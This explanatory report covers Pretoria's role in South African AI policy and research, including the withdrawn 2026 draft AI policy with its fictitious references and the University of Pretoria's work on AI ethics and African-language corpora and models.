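# Pretoria (Tshwane) as a centre of South Africa's AI policy and research

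## Why is so much of South Africa's AI policy and research in Pretoria?

Pretoria is South Africa's administrative capital and the seat of its national executive, which runs government departments and writes policy. The president's offices are in the Union Buildings, and most national departments have their head offices in the city. Several state research bodies also have their head offices there, and two public universities in the city run programmes in artificial intelligence. Nearly all of this predates official interest in AI. When ministers took up the subject in the late 2010s, they gave it to departments already in Pretoria, and those departments turned in part to nearby laboratories and universities.

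The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) is responsible for national AI policy, as well as telecommunications, broadcasting and the digitisation of government. The Department of Science, Technology and Innovation (the science department) sets research policy and pays for much of the country's public research. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) is a state research body with its main campus in Pretoria. When the deputy communications minister visited the CSIR in January 2026, the DCDT (2026) listed AI, broadband and digital infrastructure among the council's current and emerging capabilities. The University of Pretoria is a large research university whose AI work includes ethics and African languages. Tshwane University of Technology (TUT) concentrates on applied and vocational degrees and hosts a hub of the national AI institute.

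### One state, several cities

Parliament sits in Cape Town, more than a thousand kilometres south-west of Pretoria. The Supreme Court of Appeal is in Bloemfontein, and the Constitutional Court is in Johannesburg, about 65 kilometres south of Pretoria according to the University of Pretoria. This division dates from the founding of the Union of South Africa in 1910, and South Africans still argue about it. After a fire at Parliament in January 2022, the Sunday Times (2022) explained that Parliament could be moved by an act, passed under a special procedure and with more support from MPs than usual, without a constitutional amendment. A bill published by the Parliament of South Africa (2022) would have made Tshwane the new seat, but Parliament has not moved. The bill's stated reasons were the state's spending on travel and lodging for MPs, ministers and officials, and the exclusion of people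 who cannot afford the trip to Cape Town.

Tshwane is the metropolitan municipality that contains Pretoria, and there have been proposals to give the city the same name. A merger of local councils created the municipality on 5 December 2000. *Facts about the City of Tshwane*, a page based on municipal information, lists Pretoria as one of its 13 major urban areas, alongside others such as Centurion, Soshanguve and Mamelodi. The municipality had about 4.0 million residents at the 2022 census, according to the online guide *Pretoria, South Africa*. Its government, the City of Tshwane, runs local services, while the national departments with offices there are responsible for national AI policy.

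### From draft to policy, and from policy to law

A national policy is a statement of what the government intends to do. The Presidency's *National Policy Development Framework 2020* (2020), a guide for all departments, sets out the steps for making one. Officials in the responsible department study a problem, compare options and write a discussion document, traditionally a green paper. They then draft the policy and assess its likely social and economic effects. The draft goes to a forum of the civil servants who head the departments, then to a cluster of ministers with related portfolios, a Cabinet committee and finally the full Cabinet. If the public has not yet seen the draft, Cabinet approves it only for publication. The minister places it in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, with a deadline for comments. Officials then revise the text, and Cabinet approves a final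 version, traditionally a white paper.

Under the Presidency's definitions, Parliament debates and endorses a green paper before it can become a white paper. But the Presidency conceded that departments no longer kept strictly to this sequence, that some had written bills that weren't based on any policy, and that officials confused green papers, white papers, frameworks and strategies with one another.

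Even a final white paper has no force of law, so a company that ignores one commits no offence and officials cannot fine anyone under it. Binding duties and penalties need an act of Parliament, or regulations that a minister makes under an act. If the policy calls for such powers, the department must check whether existing law already provides them and, if not, draft a bill. According to *How Are Laws Made?* by the People's Assembly, a site that follows Parliament's work, the draft bill then appears in the Gazette for another round of comment before going to Parliament and the relevant committee. An act takes effect only after the president has signed it and set a date. In the meantime, existing statutes such as the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA) apply to AI systems as they do to other uses of personal data.

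The government's 2026 draft AI policy got as far as public comment. Cabinet approved it for comment on 25 March, the Gazette published it on 10 April and the public had until 10 June to respond, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The minister withdrew it on 26 April over invented references, before it could become a policy or a law. SAnews is the government's own news agency, yet the article calls the draft "the bill", so the confusion of terms that the Presidency had complained about in 2020 evidently remained.

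The Presidency estimated that developing a policy and getting it approved takes at least roughly 12 to 21 months. The stages from first diagnosis to Cabinet approval account for only seven to ten months of this, and planning for implementation, monitoring and evaluation take up the rest. The DCDT released a first AI policy framework in August 2024, and 28 months later, well past either estimate, the country has no final policy. The Presidency has found that most delays come from consultation and the chain of approvals, and that drafting goes faster, but the trouble with the AI policy was in the drafting.

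Parliament has a role in AI policy before any bill exists, because its committees can question ministers and officials about their work. But this power has limits. In November 2026, the officials rewriting the AI policy told the communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new text, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

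### The presidential commission of 2019

The government's interest in AI began with a commission on a wider subject, the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" (4IR). Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, popularised the phrase to describe the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies. In December 2018 the Department of Telecommunications and Postal Services (2018) invited nominations for the advisory body in a Gazette notice headed *Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed the 30 members of the commission (PC4IR) in 2019 and chaired it himself, with Tshilidzi Marwala, then head of the University of Johannesburg, as his deputy. Under its terms of reference, the commission was to produce a national strategy, with advice on research, skills, infrastructure, funding and the coordination of government programmes.

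The commission presented its report on 6 August 2020, at an online meeting that Ramaphosa was to chair (South African government, 2020, *President Cyril Ramaphosa receives Presidential Commission Report on 4IR, 6 Aug*). Because the president also led the commission, its proposals had a good chance of a hearing in Cabinet, which approved the report in September, but his leadership gave them no budget or legal force. The communications minister published the report in the Gazette on 23 October "for general information", not as a draft policy for comment.

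In its *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020), the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution made eight recommendations. It wanted a national AI institute to do research and train people, because it regarded AI as a "bedrock technology" for all the others and held that the state needed its own ability to research and apply it. The commission proposed short, stackable qualifications that would let people enter and leave education throughout their working lives. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity, and anonymised public datasets that outsiders could use. The five acts it named for review deal with space, broadcasting signals, disaster management and the weather service. Finally, it proposed a coordination council to stop government, business, labour and universities from duplicating one another's work.

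The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies gave the fullest official account of what came next in a 2023 address to the National Council of Provinces, Parliament's second chamber. The department finished an implementation plan in March 2022, about 17 months after the report appeared in the Gazette. The AI institute followed on 30 November 2022 as a partnership between the department, the University of Johannesburg and TUT. The heads of the two universities and the minister announced it in a joint article, *South Africa's new National Artificial Intelligence Institute can help transform our economy* (Mpedi, Maluleke and colleagues, 2022). The main later step on data was the National Data and Cloud Policy of 2024, which is in the OECD's list *AI initiatives from South Africa*.

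| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Found an AI institute | Carried out in November 2022, with hubs at two universities |
| Invest in skills | Partly carried out: the DCDT and a state training institute sought partners for digital skills courses |
| Secure public data and open it to innovators | Partly carried out: a data and cloud policy in 2024 |
| Build infrastructure | Partly carried out: an auction of radio spectrum to six operators raised over R14 billion |
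| Review and amend legislation | No amendment in the DCDT's 2023 account |
| Create a platform for advanced manufacturing | No platform in that account |
| Offer incentives to new industries | No new incentive in that account |
| Set up a coordination council | No council in that account; the DCDT described itself as coordinator |

Some of these entries deserve caution. The spectrum auction had been pending for seven years, so it can hardly be credited to the commission, and the department reported it under a separate heading. Manufacturing and tax incentives belong largely to other departments, so their absence from one department's speech is weak evidence that nobody acted on them. The council's case is clearer, since the department had itself taken over the role of "lead facilitator and coordinator". The department later launched a National AI Stakeholder Forum, a standing platform for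 government, universities, industry and civil society, which covers some of the same ground. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Communications and Digital Technologies on launch of national AI stakeholder forum* quotes the deputy minister playing down coordination ("Coordination is when you receive a document") in favour of collaboration.

The institute also differs from the commission's design, because the department shared the capability with two universities, one of them in Johannesburg, while the commission had wanted it inside the state. The commission also studied the strategies of 13 other countries, and the lessons informed South Africa's ten-year plan for research and innovation, according to the International Science Council (2025).

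### What Johannesburg and Cape Town do

The commission's history is evidence against treating Pretoria as the only centre of South African AI. Its deputy chair ran a university in Johannesburg, and the AI institute opened its first hub there. The strength of this objection depends on which function is being considered.

Johannesburg has the better claim as a centre for AI companies. It is the country's commercial capital and the home of Lelapa AI, a start-up that makes language technology for African languages. Companies there can still draw on research in Pretoria, which is a fast train ride away. One of Lelapa's founders, Vukosi Marivate, is a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria.

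Research is spread over all three cities. Johannesburg has the University of Johannesburg and the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits). In May 2026, the DCDT chose Benjamin Rosman of Wits to chair a seven-member panel of experts to help it repair the AI policy, as Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*. Two members, Marivate and the CSIR's Jabu Mtsweni, came from Pretoria's research institutions. Another, Alison Gillwald, came from the University of Cape Town and the think tank Research ICT Africa.

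Cape Town has its own specialism in AI safety. In September 2025 the University of Cape Town and the Global Centre on AI Governance opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which will run a three-year programme of research, training and policy work, according to ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025). Jonathan Shock, interim director of the university's AI initiative, told IT-Online that safety research had concentrated on existential risks and paid far less attention to election disinformation, surveillance and labour markets in African societies. He also argued that the diversity of African data, which makes many imported systems work badly, could make African tools more robust elsewhere. The hub is new, and these are aims rather than findings. Its partners include the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR), a network of university groups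 that the CSIR coordinates from Pretoria.

Funding is harder to tie to one city. The National Treasury, the science department and the National Research Foundation, which awards research grants, are all in Pretoria, but Parliament in Cape Town must approve the budget. Private capital is mostly in Johannesburg. Foreign funders can bypass Pretoria. The Cape Town hub, for example, is one of 13 laboratories in the AI for Development programme, an official of Canada's International Development Research Centre said at the launch.

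Pretoria has its strongest claim in deciding policy. Rosman's panel can only advise. The minister weighs its recommendations, the DCDT rewrites the policy and Cabinet approves it. No university or company in any of the three cities has a vote. This claim does not extend to legislation, however. Whitehead reported that MPs were weighing a dedicated AI act in November 2026. If they went ahead, Parliament would pass the binding rules in Cape Town, even if officials in Pretoria wrote the first draft.

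## What does the national AI policy say, and where does it stand?

South Africa has no AI policy in force. Since April 2024 the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) has published a discussion document, a framework and a full draft policy. The minister withdrew the draft 16 days after it was published. Officials are rewriting it and do not expect to publish a new version before March 2027. The withdrawn draft is still the best guide to the government's thinking because the rewrite starts from it.

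### The discussion document and the 2024 framework

The DCDT hoped its April 2024 discussion document would get government and business talking about AI. *South Africa takes first steps to crafting AI policy* (Pretorius, Ongeso and Valodia, 2024) reports that some readers thought the document a good first step, while others found it full of errors and half-finished ideas. A key complaint was that it ignored the government's own draft policy on data and cloud computing, although AI systems depend on both.

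The *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* followed in 2024. Some sources date it to August and others to October, apparently because the department released it twice. Madondo's *The National AI Policy Framework* gives 14 August, when the DCDT invited comments by email. IT-Online noted that the text was not yet on the department's website. The law firm Michalsons dates formal publication to 16 October, while Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework* gives 25 October, with comments open until 29 November. The department later used the August date.

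Officials organised the framework around the "Futures Triangle", a method from futures studies that sorts the influences on a country into three groups. The "push of the present" covers forces already at work, such as technical progress and economic competition. The "pull of the future" covers aspirations, including new industries and a fairer society. The "weight of the past" covers obstacles such as unequal access to education and the internet, slow institutions and outdated law. These influences can conflict, and the triangle helps identify the conflicts but has no rule for resolving them. For example, if schools adopt AI quickly, those that already have computers and good connections will gain most unless the state pays for infrastructure first.

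The framework has twelve "strategic pillars", according to the OECD and ITLawCo's *SA National AI Policy Framework overview and commentary*. They range from talent and digital infrastructure to a code of conduct for AI professionals. Most are topics for government action, and the framework left much of that action undecided. In *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024) called for clearer plans for carrying it out and fitting its parts together. The department also did not commit to binding law. TechCentral reported that the eventual policy would be the basis for regulations and "potentially an AI Act".

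### What the 2026 draft proposed

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) received 32 submissions on the framework and drew on them for its 86-page *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The policy's reference list includes 28 of the submitters, among them Microsoft, Huawei, the state electricity company Eskom and the City of Cape Town. Pretoria's research institutions are represented by CAIR and the University of Pretoria's Centre for Child Law, but the City of Tshwane is not listed.

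The draft has six pillars:

- capacity and talent development
- AI for inclusive growth and job creation
- responsible governance
- ethical and inclusive AI
- cultural preservation and international integration
- human-centred deployment

The policy had only five of its six pillars when officials briefed Parliament in February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). The missing pillar was growth and jobs. The department grouped 14 "building blocks" under the six pillars, and several of these are the framework's old pillars under nearly the same names.

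The department chose a risk-based approach to regulation, based partly on the European Union's AI Act, in which systems that could do more harm face stricter rules. Its examples of high-risk uses include credit scoring, law enforcement, healthcare and the control of water and electricity supplies. It wanted audits, bias tests and human rights assessments for such systems. But it offered no test for deciding which tier a system belongs in, and no example of an "unacceptable" risk, although it planned to draft rules on such risks first. Officials also wrote that some highly capable foundation models (large general-purpose systems) present "unpredictable risks" and need their own thresholds, which they left to later policy.

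Under the draft's timetable, the department would finalise the policy and publish draft rules on unacceptable risks in 2025/26. In 2026/27 it would bring in rules for high-risk uses, adopt strategies for each sector, and start designing and funding the new institutions. Everything else would follow in 2027/28. The timetable was already out of date when the draft appeared in the Gazette on 10 April 2026, because the 2025/26 financial year had ended on 31 March. The department gave no estimate of the cost.

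It proposed seven new bodies "for regulation of AI".

| Proposed body | Task | Overlap or open question |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or Office | Coordinate policy and its implementation | The DCDT would lead implementation too |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical rules on bias, privacy and fairness | Might be a non-profit company, with no stated power to enforce anything |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit systems and issue certificates | Another passage proposes a separate independent body for certification |
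| AI Ombudsperson Office | Let people challenge AI-driven decisions and obtain redress | No stated power over companies |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people when liability for harm is hard to determine | No stated source of money |
| National AI Safety Institute | Advance the science of AI safety and write guidelines with foreign counterparts | The Ethics Board would review guidelines too |
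| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Track the efficiency of public services | Would use AI to watch the government, so it is hardly a regulator of AI |

The department modelled the Superfund on the Road Accident Fund, a state insurer that uses a fuel levy to compensate people injured on the roads. But the department named no equivalent of the levy to fund the Superfund.

The draft refers to an AI Regulatory Authority in one section and an "AI Regulatory Council" in the next, without explaining the change. The second section also includes a "National AI Regulatory Forum", in which existing regulators would coordinate their work. According to Baker McKenzie, officials had told Parliament in February that they preferred several sector regulators to a single AI regulator, but the published draft had both. A bank that used AI might have answered to the Reserve Bank, the Information Regulator,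 the new authority and the Ethics Board. Some of this looks like carelessness. For example, the entry on the Commission discusses the legal status of "the Board", and the same sentence appears in the entry on the Ethics Board just below.

### A refused loan under the draft and under POPIA

If a bank's automated system refused a woman in Mamelodi a loan, the proposals of the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies would have required the bank to notify her in plain language that an automated decision had affected her, and to tell her about her rights. Because the proposals classed credit scoring as high-risk, the bank would also have owed her a "sufficiently explainable" account of the result. The draft sets no standard for what is sufficient, so the bank might have needed only to list the factors that counted against her, or it might have had to tell her what change would have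 got her the loan.

She could then have challenged the refusal, first with the bank and then with the AI Ombudsperson. Compensation is more doubtful, because the Superfund was for cases where it is hard to tell who is liable, and here the bank plainly made the decision. The ombudsperson was to provide "redress", but the draft does not specify whether this meant money, a new decision or an apology. Even if Cabinet had adopted the policy unchanged, she could not have enforced it until Parliament or a minister made it law.

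POPIA, by contrast, is already binding. Section 71 bars decisions with legal or otherwise substantial effects on a person if they rest solely on automated profiling, and it explicitly mentions creditworthiness. It exempts some decisions connected with concluding a contract, such as a loan agreement. To rely on this exception after refusing a loan, a bank must let the applicant make representations and provide enough information about the system's underlying logic for the applicant to do so. If the bank doesn't, the applicant can complain to the Information Regulator or sue for damages.

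The word "solely" weakens section 71. If a loan officer reviews the score before refusing the applicant, the bank can argue that the section does not apply. The section also contains no separate duty to tell the applicant that the decision was automated, and people seldom challenge automated decisions they do not know about. The draft policy would have helped most on these two points, because its duty to notify covered any AI system that affected a person. It added less on explaining and challenging decisions than its long list of new bodies suggests.

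### How the draft fell

On 24 April 2026 the organisation Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft. The next day the news site News24 reported that some of the works cited did not exist and that experts suspected AI "hallucinations", meaning plausible inventions by a language model. News24 had identified at least six fictitious sources among the 67 references, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that 10% or more of the academic references were fictitious. Of the 67 entries, 28 are submissions on the framework, so six fictitious sources would be about 15% of the remaining 39.

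Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the credibility of the whole text, SAnews reported. Cabinet, which had approved the draft for publication, did not approve the withdrawal until June. The minister in the Presidency announced that approval on 5 June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The formal notice followed in the Gazette of 12 June, as ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported. The official invitation to comment therefore stayed open until its deadline of 10 June, more than six weeks after Malatsi had withdrawn the draft.

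Officials explained themselves to Parliament's communications committee on 26 May. Moonstone reported that the director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, traced the references to a document from Chile that staff had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the chairperson asked whether the invented references in the policy had come from that document, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it because the investigation was still open. She said two officials had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it.

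There is reason to doubt that the invented references came from a Chilean text. The reference list contains seven journal articles on AI law, policy and ethics in South Africa or Africa. None of the seven has a link or digital identifier, though nearly all the technical articles do. If the invented references are among these seven, a Chilean text is an unlikely source, and undisclosed use of a chatbot is the simpler explanation.

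The department suspended the two officials as a precaution, without a finding of guilt. Some MPs suspected it was scapegoating them, because many people had handled the draft before publication. Malatsi conceded that the department had "a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". He also admitted that his own office had not checked each reference, according to ITWeb. By September he was blunter, judging by the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. The African National Congress (ANC), a rival of Malatsi's Democratic Alliance, blamed him personally in its *Statement on Minister Malatsi’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The party had an obvious interest in blaming him, but he did sign the notice that published the draft. Cabinet is open to the same criticism, since the draft also went through its committees.

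The department has promised rules on disclosing AI use and verifying the output, and is working with the National School of Government on guidance for other departments. Neither Malatsi nor Jordan-Dyani wanted to ban AI from official drafting. That seems right, because a clerk who looked up 39 references would have caught the problem in an afternoon, whatever tool had produced them.

### Was the rest of the draft sound?

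TechCentral (2026) reported that Malatsi told MPs the draft had been a starting point for public input and that much of its content had not faced significant challenge. That would mean the policy needs new citations and some revision. But the lack of objections proves little, because the public had only 16 days with the text before the scandal took over the discussion.

ASSAf (2026), the national science academy, criticised the draft's conceptual clarity, its coherence and its fragmented institutions, and called for stronger evidence and expert oversight. The draft's footnotes bear out the academy's complaint about evidence. Of the 24, 22 support textbook definitions of AI, machine learning and deep learning, and the other two cite the Futures Triangle and a quotation from the OECD. The draft cites no source, real or invented, for any particular proposal, including those for risk tiers and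 seven new bodies.

The draft also contradicts itself on personal data. In the part on start-ups, the department wanted non-private data treated as a public good, and in the next sentence it wanted the same for "local personal data" because of its commercial value. In the part on privacy, it called for strict enforcement of POPIA, including limits on how much personal data anyone collects and for what purpose. On computing, it recommended relying on foreign cloud providers, then gave the "contrary view" that this endangers sensitive data, without choosing between the two.

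In the draft's explanatory note, the department described the text as a "work-in-progress" with deliberately open wording, so that industry and experts could help settle the definitions. That is a fair answer to complaints about undefined terms, since consultation has little purpose if every detail is already fixed. But it does not justify the confusion over institutions, because people cannot usefully comment on a regulator when they cannot tell whether the government is proposing one body or two. Cabinet seems to have accepted that the draft's problems went beyond its bibliography. According to SAnews, it wanted the draft reworked so that the policy "achieves its intended goals" and sets national standards for the ethical use of AI.

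Malisa-van der Walt (2026) argued in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that the new draft must win back public trust. Better footnotes will help, but readers who have been misled once will probably also want to know who wrote the text and who checked it.

### The redraft

The panel advising on the new version has two members from Pretoria, Vukosi Marivate and Jabu Mtsweni, who heads information and cybersecurity at the CSIR. MyBroadband also lists the chair, Benjamin Rosman; Alison Gillwald; Heather Irvine, a competition lawyer; Tshepo Feela of the National Planning Commission; and Lufuno Tshikalange, an advocate who specialises in privacy and cyber law. Rosman wants the policy to protect people from harm, encourage innovation and build lasting national capability, according to Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel*.

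The panel's members work unpaid and had to declare conflicts of interest. They review the evidence and references and make written recommendations. MPs asked Malatsi how he had chosen them and why he had not held a wider colloquium. He replied that the panel offered a balance of skills and that officials would still consult others, ITWeb reported. Asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, he answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't". The DCDT had already set up an expert advisory council on AI in April 2024, according to Engineering News, so having outside experts did not by itself prevent the failure.

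The schedule has slipped. In May the department planned to finish drafting by September, take the text to Cabinet in November and December, and publish it for comment in January 2027. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that by September Malatsi was promising the text by March. The drafting team then had until 30 November to finish, and the text was due before Cabinet by March, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the text will not be published until Cabinet approves it for comment. If the public again gets 60 days to comment and officials then need time to revise the text, a final policy is very unlikely before the middle of 2027. Under the original timetable, rules for high-risk systems would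 have been in force by then.

Parliament has had little information in the meantime, because the officials rewriting the draft had no mandate to brief its committee in November. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that the committee was considering a dedicated AI act. This would go further than the withdrawn draft, which mentioned legislation only as an option for some sectors, starting with the applications that most directly affect people's safety and rights. An act could give an ombudsperson the power to make a bank reconsider a refused loan, which a policy cannot do. But Parliament would have to pass it first, so the applicant in Mamelodi will have to rely on POPIA for some time yet.

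## What does the University of Pretoria contribute to AI ethics and African-language AI?

Researchers at the University of Pretoria had worked for years on ethical AI and cultural preservation, the subjects of two of the withdrawn draft's six pillars. The philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem led the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. She credits the research network CAIR with giving her room to develop AI ethics as a discipline in South Africa. The computer scientist Vukosi Marivate builds datasets and models for South African languages.

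### CAIR and its groups in Pretoria

Tommie Meyer and Deshen Moodley founded CAIR in November 2011 as a joint centre of the CSIR and the University of KwaZulu-Natal. The CSIR described it as one of the largest AI research centres in Africa. Four more universities, including Pretoria, joined in 2015, and the CSIR began coordinating the network, according to the University of Pretoria. The science department provides most of the funding under a national plan for research in information and communications technology.

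By 2020 CAIR had nine research groups at six universities. Three were in Pretoria, in the departments of philosophy, informatics and statistics, according to the University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020). The philosophy group, which works on AI ethics, is still active. Ruttkamp-Bloem (2026) signed as its leader in *Call for Papers*, which invites submissions to this year's Southern African Conference for AI Research. The evidence that the other two are active is weaker. Alta de Waal, who represented the statistics group, is on the conference's steering committee as a Pretoria professor, but she could hold that role even if the group were inactive. The committee has no one from Pretoria's informatics department.

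### Ruttkamp-Bloem and the UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, decided in November 2019 to prepare a global standard on AI ethics. It appointed 24 experts to draft the text, and Ruttkamp-Bloem won election as their chair, as Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* reported. The group started work in March 2020 and had until September to produce a draft. Member states then negotiated over the draft and adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation is not binding. It sets out values and principles, and the policy areas where governments should apply them. Ruttkamp-Bloem joined COMEST, UNESCO's standing commission on the ethics of science and technology, in 2020 and now chairs it. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, also lists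 her as a member of the UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body.

In 2020 she explained that a global standard was hard to write because AI affects so many parts of society and countries differ so much in their readiness for it. She also distinguished transparency, which concerns how people design, develop and deploy a system, from explainability, which concerns its results. With transparency, the woman in Mamelodi whose bank refused her a loan would learn that the bank had trained its model on past customers, but she would need explainability to find out why it had turned her down.

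Principles like these are easier to adopt than to apply. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) noted that more than 80 ethics guides existed by mid-2019, but that the theory was still too abstract to help people who design AI systems much. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) argued that governments, too, often draw on ethical principles and then fail to act on them. If both are right, a recommendation that no court can enforce may do little more than make governments look responsible.

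Ruttkamp-Bloem (2020), in *The quest for actionable AI ethics*, wrote that guidelines on the whole seemed to have no significant impact on AI practices. She proposed changing how people do AI ethics, with concrete research across several disciplines and an approach based on virtue ethics, which emphasises good character more than rules. Everyone involved in AI would take responsibility for their own actions and hold others accountable for theirs. She called the intended result "AI ethics capital" and considered it essential for AI that people can continue to trust.

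Under her approach, the analyst who built the bank's credit model would check whether its data put people from Mamelodi at a disadvantage, and colleagues would object if the analyst didn't. That could prevent an unfair refusal, whereas a complaint under POPIA comes after one. But it depends on people who want to behave well, or on colleagues with the power to make them, and it gives the applicant no remedy. The approach therefore works better as a supplement to binding law than as a substitute.

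A better defence of non-binding instruments is that they can shape binding ones later. South Africa's experience partly supports this. Its 2026 draft national policy names the UNESCO Recommendation as a benchmark, so the officials who wrote the draft at least knew of the Recommendation, but the policy would not have been binding either.

### Why languages with little digital text are hard for AI

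A language model learns by predicting words in very large amounts of text, so it learns little about a language that rarely appears there. English accounts for 53% of internet content and local African languages for 0.02%, according to the University of Pretoria's *Beyond the symbols*, an account of Marivate's inaugural address. Yet *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) notes that only 8.7% of South Africans speak English at home.

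Grammar and spelling make the shortage worse for some languages. In *AfriScience-MT*, Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026) had the same 7,605 English sentences translated into six African languages. The Northern Sotho version has about 256,000 tokens (roughly, words) and the isiZulu version only about 139,000, because isiZulu often uses one long word where Northern Sotho uses several. Each isiZulu word therefore appears less often, so a model has fewer examples of it to learn from.

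### How to build a parallel corpus

Marivate leads Data Science for Social Impact (DSFSI), a research group in the computer science department. Its main products include parallel corpora, which are collections of sentences matched with their translations, used to train translation models. *Preparing the Vuk'uzenzele and ZA-gov-multilingual South African multilingual corpora* (Lastrucci, Dzingirai and colleagues, 2023) presents two corpora built from text that the government had already translated into the country's official languages.

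The team began by downloading 53 editions of *Vuk'uzenzele*, a government newspaper, and 162 statements issued after Cabinet meetings. The newspaper was harder to use because it comes as PDF files and only a few of its English articles have translations, so someone had to pick out those articles and tidy each text by hand. The team then removed bullet points, stray spaces and paragraph numbers, and used a program to split the text into sentences.

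To match the sentences they used LASER, a system from Facebook's AI researchers that turns a sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists, whatever their language. For two lists *a* and *b*, the team calculated the cosine similarity:

(*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides this sum by the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their direction affects the score. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the team counted a pair of sentences as a match if it scored at least 0.65.

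The eleven languages form 55 possible pairs. The newspaper yielded up to about 2,200 matches per pair, and the Cabinet statements up to nearly 19,000. When the team used the data to train an existing translation model, the larger set gave much better results. Setswana-to-English translation scored 2.8 with the newspaper and 29.7 with the Cabinet statements on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100.

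But more matches did not always mean better translation. In the Cabinet statements, isiNdebele and Tshivenda had more matches with each other than any other pair, yet they scored lowest when translated into English, at 8.0 and 9.7. LASER may have made wrong matches in languages it handled badly, or the two languages may have had fewer matches with English. Lastrucci and colleagues acknowledged that linguists still needed to check the translations. They tested only translation into English, which is usually the easier direction.

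### A Setswana model and 3,000 hours of speech

The group used some of the same government text for PuoBERTa (Marivate, Mots'Oehli and colleagues, 2023), a model of Setswana, the home language of about five million South Africans. They collected 4.5 million tokens from official documents, the Bible, children's books, school materials and news. They then trained the model to fill in hidden words, which took about three days on a single graphics card.

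PuoBERTa nearly matched the best multilingual model at labelling parts of speech, scoring 83.4 out of 100 against 83.8, but it was well behind at identifying names, with 78.2 against 89.4. The team also trained a version on five times as much text by adding JW300, a religious corpus that had since disappeared from its public archive. This version scored higher than every other model on parts of speech, but it improved on the first by less than three points on each of the three tasks, so losing JW300 did less damage than its size suggests.

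The group's largest dataset is Swivuriso, which contains 3,000 hours of speech in seven languages and whose name means "proverbs" in Xitsonga. Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (*Swivuriso*, 2025) paid more than 2,300 people to record themselves, mostly at home and for no more than 20 minutes at a time. In some recordings, people read aloud from sources that include a grain farmers' magazine and goat-keeping manuals. In the others, they answer questions that first-language speakers wrote directly in each language to avoid translated English.

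The team tested speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. OpenAI's Whisper model scored 223% on Setswana before any extra training. The rate can exceed 100% because Whisper can add words that nobody said. Its error rate fell to 13% after training on Swivuriso.

Whisper trained on NCHLT, an older South African corpus, had a 71% error rate on Swivuriso. Whisper trained on Swivuriso had a 29% error rate on NCHLT, only five points worse than on Swivuriso's own test, and the team concluded that Swivuriso covers a broader range of speech. That seems right, but the results are less one-sided than the team's account. The model trained on NCHLT had an error rate of only 14% on NCHLT, about half that of the Swivuriso model, so the broader coverage came with lower accuracy on that test. Swivuriso's Sesotho, Setswana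 and isiNdebele recordings also include nobody over 60, which is a drawback for tools meant for clinics and farms.

Swivuriso is already in use. *From Monolingual to Multilingual* (2026) draws on 50 hours per language to test a newer design of speech recogniser.

### How the largest models compare

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers tests of several general-purpose models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. All of the models scored higher in English than their average across the African languages. Translating into African languages was especially hard. Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted isiZulu texts by topic about as well as English ones, but sorting takes much less command of a language than writing.

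*AfriScience-MT* includes results for newer models. Its translators started with full scientific papers, but these took up to ten times as long to translate as ordinary text, so they switched to short summaries of 230 papers and created scientific terms where a language had none. Abdulmumin and colleagues tested two commercial models, each with ten sample translations in its instructions, against NLLB, an openly available translation model small enough for a university to retrain. The scores are from COMET, a program that estimates translation quality.

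| Model | English to Northern Sotho | English to isiZulu | Average, six languages in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB as released | 70.7 | 66.0 | 65.9 |
| NLLB after training on the new corpus | 70.7 | 66.0 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.1 | 65.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7 | 66.2 | 68.3 |

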